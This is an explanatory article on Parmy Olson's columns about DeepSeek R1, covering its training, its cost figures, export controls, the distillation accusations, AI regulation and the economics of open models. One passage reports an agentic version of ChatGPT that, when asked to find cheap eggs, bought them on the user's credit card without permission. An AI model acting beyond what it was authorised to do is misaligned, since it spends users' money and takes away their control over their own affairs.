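# Parmy Olson's columns on DeepSeek and the US–China AI race

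## DeepSeek R1 and what Olson wrote about it

Parmy Olson is a technology columnist for Bloomberg Opinion. In January and February 2025, she wrote about DeepSeek, a small Chinese company whose AI model R1 roughly matched one of the best American systems and was free to download. In the same weeks, as the United States and China competed over the technology, she also wrote about the rules governments should set for AI companies.

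Olson had covered the industry for years. Her speaker biography, SXSW London's *Parmy Olson*, lists earlier reporting jobs at the Wall Street Journal and Forbes and a book on the hacker collective Anonymous. Her later book, *Supremacy* (2024), follows Sam Altman of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, an AI lab that is now part of Google. In Five Books' *Books by Parmy Olson*, the Financial Times journalist Andrew Hill describes its thesis as being that both men had a vision of a world-altering technology, which corporate interests turned into a commercial product. The book won the Financial Times and Schroders business book award in December 2024 (Roush, 2024, *Bloomberg's Olson wins FT's Business Book of the Year*), about seven weeks before DeepSeek made headlines. Altman and Hassabis reappear in her columns.

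### The company and its model

Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in 2023 in Hangzhou, in eastern China, as a side project of his hedge fund, according to The Star's *Five things to know about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (2026). The fund, High-Flyer, used AI to make trading decisions, so it already owned the right hardware. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that by 2022 it had a cluster of 10,000 A100s, powerful AI chips from the American company Nvidia. Soon afterwards the US government restricted sales of those chips to China, as part of a series of limits known as export controls.

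*Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, a Stanford analysis by Mok, describes DeepSeek as a flat organisation of recent graduates and doctoral students from Chinese universities. Liang told interviewers that Chinese firms had enough capital but lacked the confidence to do more than follow others. His goal was artificial general intelligence, a machine that can learn and understand tasks as a person does. High-Flyer paid for the early work. *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (Griessel, 2026) names the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL as outside backers of a later $15 billion funding round.

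DeepSeek builds foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models that chatbots and other products run on. These models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In December 2024 the company released V3, a general-purpose model, and its researchers used V3's base version to make R1.

R1 is a reasoning model. Before answering a hard question, it writes out a chain of intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of tokens long, in which it can try an approach, check the result and start again. The British magazine Prospect explained that this method makes a system slower but more accurate.

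*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company's researchers got a model to work this way. They began with an experimental version, R1-Zero, and gave it questions whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks. The model produced 16 attempts at each question. A program gave each attempt points for a correct answer and for keeping the reasoning separate from the answer in a fixed format. The researchers then subtracted the group's average score from each attempt's score and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 attempts are right and earn one point each, leaving format points aside, a right attempt comes out at about +1.7 and a wrong one at about −0.6. The training then adjusts the model to produce more text like the right attempts and less like the wrong ones.

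DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without giving it worked solutions to copy. As training went on, the model still began to write longer answers and revisit its own steps more often. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

R1-Zero's chains of reasoning were awkward to read, though, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To train R1, the researchers started with thousands of examples of readable reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, added writing and other general tasks, and finished with a round that also rewarded helpful and harmless replies. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 and 97.3% on MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, according to the news digest *DeepSeek releases R1, R1-Zero, and six smaller distilled models*. Those scores put it level with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. Mok thought that o1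 Pro, a stronger version, still gave better responses.

DeepSeek (2025) described R1 as "fully open-source" in its release notice and put it under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. "Open-weight" is more exact, because DeepSeek let people download the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers it learned in training, but kept back the training data and the code for processing it. DeepSeek also invited distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to pass on some of its abilities cheaply. It had already distilled R1 into six small models, which it published too. Developers who did not want to run R1 themselves could pay to use it over the internet, through an application programming interface (API), at $0.55 per million tokens of new input and $2.19 per million tokens of output.

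### From the release to the Paris summit

DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January 2025. Two days later American AI shares were still rallying, because President Trump had just announced Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure.

By the following Monday, 27 January, DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store, and Mok counts 51 countries besides the US where it reached the top spot. The app's assistant ran on V3, according to Interaksyon's Reuters explainer, *What is DeepSeek and why is it disrupting the AI sector?* (2025). Visitors to the company's chat site had to select DeepThink mode to try R1. Much of the commentary that week, including Olson's, credited the app's popularity to R1.

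Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17% that Monday, which took $593 billion off the company's market value (Mok gives $589 billion). StratNews Global's *Nvidia Sees Historic $593 Billion Drop Amid DeepSeek Disruption* calls this the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street, more than double the record Nvidia had set the previous September. The Nasdaq, which is heavy with technology companies, lost 3.1%. Losses spread well beyond chipmakers, and Vistra, a power company whose shares had risen on hopes of demand from data centres, fell 28.3%. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at Annex Wealth Management, explained the worry behind the selling. If DeepSeek had found a cheaper way to make good models, the industry might need fewer chips, fewer large data centres and less new electricity supply.

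Some analysts thought the market had overreacted. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, quotes Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities, who expected no major American company to build its AI on DeepSeek and saw the fall as a chance to buy. Nvidia's shares recovered about 9% the next day. Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry and a positive development, because companies might now get the same results for less money.

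On 4 February Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to use the technology for weapons or surveillance, as Fortune reported in *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). On 10 and 11 February heads of state, company chiefs and academics met in Paris for the AI Action Summit. France and India co-chaired the summit, which was the third in a series, as Nelson (2025) notes in *Three Fallacies*. The first, held in Britain in 2023, focused mainly on safety. By the Paris summit, the organisers had shifted their attention to competition and economic growth, according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). About 60 countries signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain did not.

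### The four columns

Olson wrote four opinion columns on these events, two in January about business and two in February about regulation, each within days of the news it covers. The Taipei Times (2025) printed one with a note that the column does not necessarily reflect the views of Bloomberg's editorial board or its owners. Bloomberg syndicates its columns, so newspapers reprinted them, sometimes a few days after Olson finished writing.

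*China's AI, DeepSeek, could deep-six Silicon Valley* (2025) ran in the Herald, a newspaper in Everett, Washington, on 28 January. Advisor Perspectives (2025), a site for financial advisers, had carried the same text the day before. Olson clearly wrote it while the market was still moving, since she cites a fall in Nasdaq futures and a rout "on track" to reach $1 trillion. She argues that American AI companies had mistaken their ability to raise billions for a moat, a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out, and that DeepSeek had exposed the mistake with a model built on, by her figure, $6 million of computing power. She predicts that the winners from now on will need both large amounts of computing power and the efficiency that export controls had forced on Chinese firms.

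Olson harshly criticises the American labs, arguing that they competed over benchmark rankings and neglected to turn their models into well-designed products. She writes that the industry's heavy spending now "looks like a giant waste", but concedes a few paragraphs later that it had not all been for nothing. She welcomes DeepSeek's methods as a way round the plateau in AI progress that the industry had worried about a few months earlier, and cheaper AI because it would let small organisations do more.

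Three days later, on 31 January, the Herald printed *How China's DeepSeek opened up AI better than OpenAI* (2025). Olson widens the threat from one Chinese company to all freely available models, including French and American ones. She argues that these models had turned the foundation model into a commodity, so the real money would go to people who build products on it. She also writes that DeepSeek had behaved more like the OpenAI of 2015, which promised to publish its research and share its patents, than OpenAI now did.

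A spokesman for the Open Source Initiative, which certifies software licences, told Olson that R1 was not technically open source because outsiders would have to rebuild the training process from the published paper alone. She acknowledges that bad actors can misuse open models and that R1 still made things up. In comments to her, the psychologist Gary Marcus praised DeepSeek's openness but also pointed out that the model was fairly expensive to run. Olson writes, inaccurately, that DeepSeek says it built its AI on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. *DeepSeek-R1* gives V3's base version as the starting point.

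The third column, *Google has made a dangerous U-turn on military artificial intelligence*, ran in the Indian newspaper Business Standard on 7 February, three days after Google changed its principles. It mentions neither DeepSeek nor China. Olson rejected the suggestion Hassabis made when explaining the change, that ethical principles should "evolve" with the market, and argued that Google's reversal proved companies unfit to regulate themselves. She wanted governments to write binding rules for military AI and hoped that the leaders about to meet in Paris would start that work.

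Much of the column recounts the history of Google's pledge, which the company adopted in 2018 amid protests over Project Maven, a contract to develop AI that would analyse drone footage for the US Department of Defense. Some 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work, about a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. William Fitzgerald, who helped organise the protests, told Olson that he now saw the episode as an anomaly. OpenAI and Anthropic, she notes, had both since partnered with defence contractors. She warns that automated systems could respond to one another faster than diplomats can act, but she sees automated decision making as the real problem because AI can change who, or what, decides to take a human life. Her proposed rules would require a human to oversee every military AI system, ban weapons that select targets without human approval, and make the systems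 open to audit. She also proposes an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would enforce safety standards and could impose sanctions on companies and countries.

*Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* appeared in the Deccan Herald, another Indian paper, on 15 February, the week of the summit. Olson argues that the summit's closing statement did almost nothing for safety and was weaker than the results of earlier summits, where large AI firms agreed to let a network of safety institutes test their systems. She writes that governments should have turned those voluntary commitments into law, requiring companies to run safety tests before releasing a new system and to share the results. She also wanted a deadline for binding international rules, and capability thresholds above which a system would face further audits.

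Olson draws a comparison with car safety, where thousands of people died before seatbelts became compulsory in the 1960s. She gives a much smaller example of what can go wrong. Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post asked a version of ChatGPT that can act on a user's behalf to find the cheapest eggs, and it went ahead and bought a dozen on his credit card for $31, including fees and tip. Olson mentions DeepSeek again briefly in this column when she discusses the American refusal to sign, which she says was "likely" due to growing paranoia about China.

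## What R1 cost to build

In her first DeepSeek column, Olson wrote that the company built R1 "with just $6 million in raw computing power", or roughly what one AI executive earns in the US. DeepSeek had published a similar figure a month before R1 came out, but it was for V3, the model R1 was built on. It also covered only part of what the company spent.

A model described as "cheap" may be cheap by one of four measures and expensive by another. The first is the cost of computing for the final training run, which produces the released model. The second is the cost of the whole development programme, which also includes earlier experiments, failed attempts, salaries and the purchase of chips. People call both of these the training cost, which causes much of the confusion. The third is inference cost, the cost of running the finished model each time someone uses it. The fourth is the API price,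 which developers pay for that use.

### Where the $6 million comes from

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the original figure. It reports that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours, each of which is one AI chip working for one hour, on H800s, chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour, which gives a total of $5.576 million. The company used its own cluster of 2,048 chips, so this is an estimate of what the same hours would have cost to rent.

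Training R1 itself cost a further $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. DeepSeek first disclosed the figure later in 2025, when the journal Nature published a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*.

| Stage | H800 hours | At $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
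| R1-Zero, the experimental version | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

Olson's $6 million is therefore about right for the final training runs of both models combined, although nobody outside DeepSeek could have calculated that total in January.

DeepSeek's reported GPU hours for V3 are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to estimate how much computing a model needs from its size and the amount of text it learns from. It estimates about 2.5 million GPU hours for V3, close to DeepSeek's number. Its cost estimate is $2.9 million, compared with DeepSeek's $5.6 million, because it assumes cheaper computing. The formulas cover only one training run, so they can't show how many other runs DeepSeek made first.

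### What the sum leaves out

The main omission from V3's total, as its researchers acknowledged, is the cost of earlier research and ablation experiments, which are trial runs that change or remove one component to see what it contributes. The total also excludes the cost of training an early R1-series model that the researchers used to help teach V3 some of its reasoning. The $294,000 figure for R1 leaves out the team's first trials of its methods, which it ran on a smaller model using older A100 chips. Neither figure includes salaries.

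Outsiders have tried to estimate the rest. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he cited a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a family that includes the H800. He put their cost at about $1 billion but warned that he could not be certain the report was true. For V3 alone, outside estimates run from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

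The billion dollars overstates the cost of R1, since a company uses its chips for many models over several years. But it is a better figure than $6 million to compare with a large company's budget. Olson compared the $6 million with OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round and with the $65 billion that Meta might spend on AI in 2025. Those sums pay for buildings, staff, research and running products. Meta's budget is more than 10,000 times $6 million, but only 65 times the $1 billion of chips. DeepSeek was still much poorer, but by far less than her comparison implied.

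In her second column, Olson wrote that DeepSeek reportedly used a fiftieth of the computing power of the American giants. Amodei guessed that DeepSeek's stock of chips was within a factor of two or three of those of the major American AI companies. Both numbers rest on second-hand reports and may not measure the same thing.

### What a similar American model cost

A fairer test compares one final training run with another. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B suits this comparison because Meta published its training hours and V3 performed as well or better. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts Llama's training at 30.84 million GPU hours, eleven times V3's total. Llama also used H100s, a better chip than the H800. At $2 an hour, Llama's training would have cost about $62 million, so DeepSeek's saving relative to Meta was large and real.

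CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* sets DeepSeek's figure beside Sam Altman's 2023 remark that training a foundation model had cost "much more" than $100 million. This makes the gap look even wider, but Altman was talking about models at least a year older than V3, and the cost of reaching any given level of ability had been falling quickly.

Amodei disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model he considered better than V3, had cost "a few $10M's" to train nine to twelve months before V3. He guessed that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability drops about fourfold each year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. He counted V3's somewhat weaker ability as a further factor of two, so he expected a model like it to cost about an eighth of what Sonnet had. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is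 about $45 million, so if Sonnet cost less than that, DeepSeek had saved no more than the trend predicted. He concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best", and that the real novelty was a Chinese company being first to achieve the expected savings.

The argument depends heavily on the fourfold rate, which Amodei offered as a guess. In 2020 his team estimated a factor of about 1.7 a year from better algorithms, not hardware, though he thought progress had sped up since. At 1.7, costs would be expected to fall by a factor of about 3.4, and DeepSeek would have beaten the trend if Sonnet cost more than about $19 million. Amodei also had an interest in the answer, since he ran a competitor and argued for tighter export controls in the same essay.

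One of his predictions, that American companies would soon achieve similar savings through their own work, has held up. OpenAI later released gpt-oss, an open-weight model whose 120-billion-parameter version took 2.1 million H100 hours to train, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). That is fewer hours than V3 needed, though on a better chip and for a smaller model.

### Running R1 and paying for it

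Gary Marcus's remark to Olson that R1 was still relatively expensive to run complicates the story of a cheap model.

R1 has the same design as V3, which DeepSeek designed to keep the work per token low. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning its network contains many smaller sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. For each token, V3 computes with 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or about 6%. It also stores a compressed record of the text so far, which saves memory on the chips.

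R1 writes many more tokens, though, and the user or the company running the model pays for the whole chain of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the example answers DeepSeek's researchers prepared for the model's training averaged about 6,100 tokens for mathematics and about 1,400 for general examples. The researchers also acknowledged that R1 sometimes reasons for too long about simple questions. So R1 can be cheap per token and still cost a lot per answer. Anyone who downloads R1 to run it also needs enough hardware to hold all 671 billion parameters, even though each token uses only some of them.

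Olson also compared API prices. R1 was priced at 55 cents per million input tokens and OpenAI's model at $15, which made R1 about 27 times cheaper to buy. The comparison was accurate and is useful to a business choosing between the two, but it does not show that R1 was 27 times cheaper to run, because a price includes the seller's profit or loss. Suppose OpenAI spent $5 to process a million tokens and kept the other $10, while DeepSeek sold at cost. R1 would then be about nine times cheaper to run.

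DeepSeek published figures on its own running costs in March 2025, but without OpenAI's figures, outsiders can't work out the true ratio between the two companies' costs. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party states that leading Chinese developers were offering prices that American companies struggled to match, while taking heavy losses and relying on state funds and subsidised computing. That describes the industry in 2026 and may not apply to DeepSeek's prices in January 2025. Large price cuts were common before R1. Amodei noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the API price.

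### Whether the chip limits made DeepSeek efficient

Olson attributed Chinese firms' efficiency to American chip curbs. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the same week, makes a similar argument and suggests that the controls may even have sped up China's progress.

Some of DeepSeek's engineering fits this account. Nvidia had slowed the connections between H800 chips to comply with the first round of controls, and a large model needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. The V3 team wrote software that keeps the chips computing while data is in transit, with almost no time spent waiting. Other techniques would save any lab money, however many chips it had. For example, V3's designers did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process and take up less memory.

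Miles Brundage had recently left OpenAI after six years in policy research when Schneider (2025) interviewed him for *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage*, a few days before Olson's column ran. He agreed that necessity had probably led DeepSeek to some techniques sooner than its American rivals. But he pointed out that DeepSeek itself called the controls its main bottleneck, and that Liang had said the company's problem had never been money but bans on advanced chips. If scarcity were an advantage, Brundage argued, the US should take chips away from its own companies. More chips would let DeepSeek run more experiments, train larger models and serve more users. He worried that Nvidia would use the efficiency story to lobby for looser controls.

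Amodei went further and denied that the controls were the main cause. He thought DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than American companies, and that its engineers were simply very good. The timing partly supports him. High-Flyer bought its A100s before the US restricted them, and Nvidia confirmed that the H800s reached DeepSeek before the ban on that chip, as The Decoder reported. The controls had therefore given DeepSeek a slower chip but had not yet cut off its supply.

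Olson's explanation probably accounts for some of the techniques but less of the total saving, since American labs were cutting their costs over the same period without such limits. Her wider conclusion, that future winners would need both computing power and efficiency, is compatible with Brundage's view.

### What DeepSeek took from American models

If DeepSeek built on other companies' work, those companies paid part of R1's cost. Olson wrote that R1 started from Meta's Llama, but DeepSeek trained R1's base model, V3, from scratch, so the total should not include what Meta spent on training Llama.

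The mistake probably comes from the six small models that DeepSeek released alongside R1. DeepSeek made them by training existing open-weight models on about 800,000 examples prepared for R1. *DeepSeek-R1* lists four based on Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, and two based on Llama. In those two cases, the knowledge passed from R1 into a Llama model.

Olson also mentioned that Microsoft was looking into whether DeepSeek had used OpenAI's technology without permission. That suspicion of distillation has since become a formal accusation by the US government. In early 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling their models on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that such campaigns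 let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. TechRadar's *US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations to target China's DeepSeek* reported that the State Department then sent a cable naming DeepSeek to ask its diplomats to raise the issue abroad.

The most detailed charge came in September 2026, when three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, alleged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* that DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to produce training data for V3 and R1. The agencies say Chinese companies reach American models through reseller networks that hide users' identities and through premium subscriptions shared among teams of developers. They call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of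 the data.

Their section on DeepSeek lists 12 American models and the skills that DeepSeek allegedly copied, but it includes no account records or samples of copied text. At least eight of the models, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so they could have helped with later updates to V3 and R1 but not with the versions Olson wrote about. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough to have contributed to those versions.

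In the November report, the House Homeland Security Committee repeated the broader charge that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. The committees had classified briefings and consulted American AI developers, but they also drew on the September advisory, so the report is not fully independent of it. The company records they describe came from American businesses that use Chinese models, so they would contain little about how DeepSeek trained R1.

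DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1's success depended on training on rivals' output, in documents published with the Nature paper, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. They wrote in *DeepSeek-R1* that V3's base version learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, but acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so it may have picked up some of their abilities indirectly. They said they had not deliberately added such text in the last phase of pre-training. The Chinese embassy called the White House's accusations "pure slander", PC Gamer reported in *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*.

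There is a good case that DeepSeek did not need to copy R1's reasoning. It trained R1-Zero without worked solutions, and OpenAI's o1 showed users only its final answers, which made its reasoning hard to imitate directly. Brundage said a Berkeley researcher had already announced a replication of the method, and that it worked with several algorithms, though a stronger base model helped. Any American influence more likely came through the base model, whether DeepSeek deliberately collected text from American models or found it on the web.

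Paying for such data would have added little to the total. The 800,000 or so examples that DeepSeek prepared for R1 contain about 4.3 billion tokens. Even at $100 per million tokens, several times the price Olson quoted for OpenAI, they would have cost about $430,000. If the agencies are right, DeepSeek saved more by avoiding some of the research and computing that American companies had paid for when they built the models it copied.

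## Whether cheap open models take away the US labs' advantage

Olson opened her first DeepSeek column with a private dinner in Silicon Valley in 2024, where someone asked the chief executive of a leading AI company whether he had a moat. He said yes, because nobody else had raised the billions of dollars that he had. Olson got the story from another chief executive who was there, and she names neither of them.

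A company's moat can come from a patent, from lower costs, or from the trouble customers would have in leaving. Money is a moat only if nobody can make a comparable product without spending as much. Olson's case that the labs had no such protection runs through both January columns and comes down to five steps:

1. American labs relied on outspending their rivals.
2. DeepSeek came close to their best models for far less.
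3. Customers can swap one model for another with ease.
4. Anyone can copy and improve a model whose weights are public.
5. Selling access to a foundation model therefore becomes a commodity business, in which buyers choose on price, and the profit moves to companies that build products on top.

Olson qualified this more than her headlines suggest. She wrote that heavy investment was "no longer enough on its own", which implies that it is still necessary. In the second column, she wrote that open models might never lead the market but could take an uncomfortably large share of it. She also thought DeepSeek had given American companies the "blueprints" for getting more out of their chips, and she expected Meta and others to release more efficient models within months. The companies most at risk were OpenAI and Anthropic, which mainly sell access to models, while Google and Microsoft could rely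 on their cloud and software businesses.

### What DeepSeek gave away

Software is open source when its author publishes the source code, the instructions programmers write, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. An AI model's weights are more like the finished program. They are enough to run the model, but they don't show how it was made. To learn that, an outsider would need the training data and the code that prepared it, which DeepSeek withheld. The Open Source Initiative objected to calling R1 open source for this reason. Olson reported the objection, and then ended the same column by describing OpenAI's challengers as "genuinely open AI".

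The distinction matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to know what a model learned from, but less to a competitor, who can run the weights on its own servers, train them further on its own data and sell the result. The competitor can't make the next version, though, so it depends on the original developer for upgrades. The November report from the House Homeland Security Committee states that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Neither step would disable a model that a company already has, and IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that a downloaded model can stay in use even if the developer changes the terms for later ones.

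### How close the Chinese models are

The most careful measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro, the larger version of the model DeepSeek released in April 2026, and put it about eight months behind the best American models. V4 Pro performed about as well overall as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

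CAISI treats AI models like students sitting an exam, using the record of which models solved which tasks to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

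The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on each of three sets of competition mathematics. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting software in a different programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI is a US government agency and may not be a neutral judge of a Chinese model, but it committed to its benchmarks in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's results to check its set-up. Chris McGuire notes in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that DeepSeek's own researchers put V4 three to six months behind. McGuire thought the true gap might be widening, because American labs were using AI to speed up their development.

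Two newer Chinese models came a little closer to the leading American ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2, released in June, similar overall to an OpenAI model from the previous December. In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on some prominent benchmarks. K3 did less well when British and American government testers had it attack a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

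Olson was right that Chinese labs could come close, but eighteen months later they were still six to eight months behind. That lead has some value to a lab that sells the best model available, but it's weak protection against competitors because it lasts only as long as the lab keeps paying for the next model.

### Who switched, and how easily

The House committees looked at three American companies that use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 each to run. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main in-house model of its Cursor coding tool, on a Moonshot model.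 This became public only when an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

DoorDash's answers to the committees are the best evidence on how easily companies can switch models. It said that one Chinese model, embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months to replace, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. Airbnb spreads its risk across several models. Qwen is one of 13 behind its customer service agent, according to the Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies*.

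Easy switching can help US labs as well as hurt them. Quartz (2026) reported that DoorDash's researchers said Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 both beat the older Anthropic models they had been using, and cost less. Anthropic could therefore lose that business to Moonshot or keep it with a better product. The Chinese labs don't have a lasting advantage over one another either. McGuire noted that V4 Pro cost more than two Chinese rivals that performed about as well.

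The investment blogger Dubach points out in *AI Models Are the New Rebar* that the main exception to easy switching is a model that a customer has trained further on its own data, because that work doesn't transfer to another model. He thinks this affects only a small fraction of uses. But customisation is one of the main attractions of open weights, so some companies that chose them for their flexibility may find it harder to switch.

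Market-wide figures also support Olson's view, at least on volume. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that in July 2026 Chinese models held the top five places by weekly tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models. According to the House report, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model site over the previous year, and the best American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

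None of these figures measures spending. OpenRouter probably attracts developers who care about price and switch models readily, and its data leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Many people download a model and never put it to practical use. Spending figures, however, understate the use of open models. Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing, so their use of Chinese models would not appear in any developer's sales. Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, though CAISI reports that its sales had doubled every year since 2022.

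### Whether access has become a commodity

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, has made the strongest case against calling AI models a commodity. In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, Thompson (2026) starts by distinguishing research, a fixed cost that a company pays once however much it sells, from running the model, a cost that grows with every sale. A company that uses an open-weights model avoids the research cost but still has to pay to run the model for its customers.

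He also denies that tokens are interchangeable the way gallons of oil are, because one model may need far more of them than another to reach the same answer. In July 2026 Kimi K3 cost half as much per output token as the American model Sol, so it would lose its price advantage if it used twice as many tokens. Thompson cites reports that K3 does use significantly more.

The figures below show how much prices can differ between models. The October figures come from *DeepSeek Dials Up the Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic* (Wright, 2026).

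| Model | Date | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | $1.74 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | May 2026 | $0.75 | $4.50 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | $3.00 | $15.00 |
| Sol | July 2026 | $5.00 | $30.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | October 2026 | $0.035 | $0.12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | $10.00 | $50.00 |

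GPT-6 Astra's output costs more than 400 times as much as V4.1-Flash's, but Astra is OpenAI's flagship and V4.1-Flash is a small, fast model. CAISI made a fairer comparison between V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, which are about equally capable, by measuring what each cost to run on tasks that both solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and the results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This advantage was real but modest, and it was new, since CAISI had found in 2025 that DeepSeek's earlier models were behind American ones on both cost and performance.

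The American labs have priced their everyday models much as one would expect from Olson's argument. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80%, and Anthropic launched Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026). Even these lower prices may not have been low enough. *Has the AI race shifted*, a commentary by Shao and Graylin (2026) in favour of open models, cites test results in which a new version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash came within one point of Luna on an index of general ability and still cost 60% less per task after OpenAI's cut.

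Prices for the most capable models have held up far better. Olson quoted $15 per million input tokens for the OpenAI model she compared with R1. Twenty-one months later, OpenAI charged $10 per million for GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model. The best Chinese models have become more expensive, and K3's output costs nearly seven times what R1's did.

An investor told Axios that open models might eventually handle 95% of companies' queries and leave 5% to OpenAI or Anthropic. The effect on the labs depends on how much that 5% is worth. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, said that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less. If 95 of every 100 queries cost one cent each and the other five cost 50 cents each, the labs would collect $2.50 of every $3.45 spent, or 72%. If their queries cost only ten times as much as the others, their share would fall to 34%. The labs can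 withstand losing most of the volume as long as customers with hard problems keep paying a large premium, which depends on the labs staying ahead.

### Who earns the money instead

Olson expected the profit to go to people who build products on top of models, and Cursor is an example. Its parent, Anysphere, built Composer 2 on a base model from Moonshot. Anysphere says Composer 2 performs comparably to top OpenAI and Anthropic models at a fraction of the cost, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. SpaceX was to buy Cursor for $60 billion, according to a news report quoted on Slashdot. Most of that value went to Anysphere, which had turned Moonshot's model into a product programmers wanted.

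One of Olson's own examples, however, suggests that companies building on cheap models may be no better protected from competitors than the labs are. She mentioned a developer who said he had used R1 to clone the AI search engine Perplexity without writing any code. If products can be copied that easily, these companies would need something a model can't reproduce, such as a large base of loyal users or data that nobody else has.

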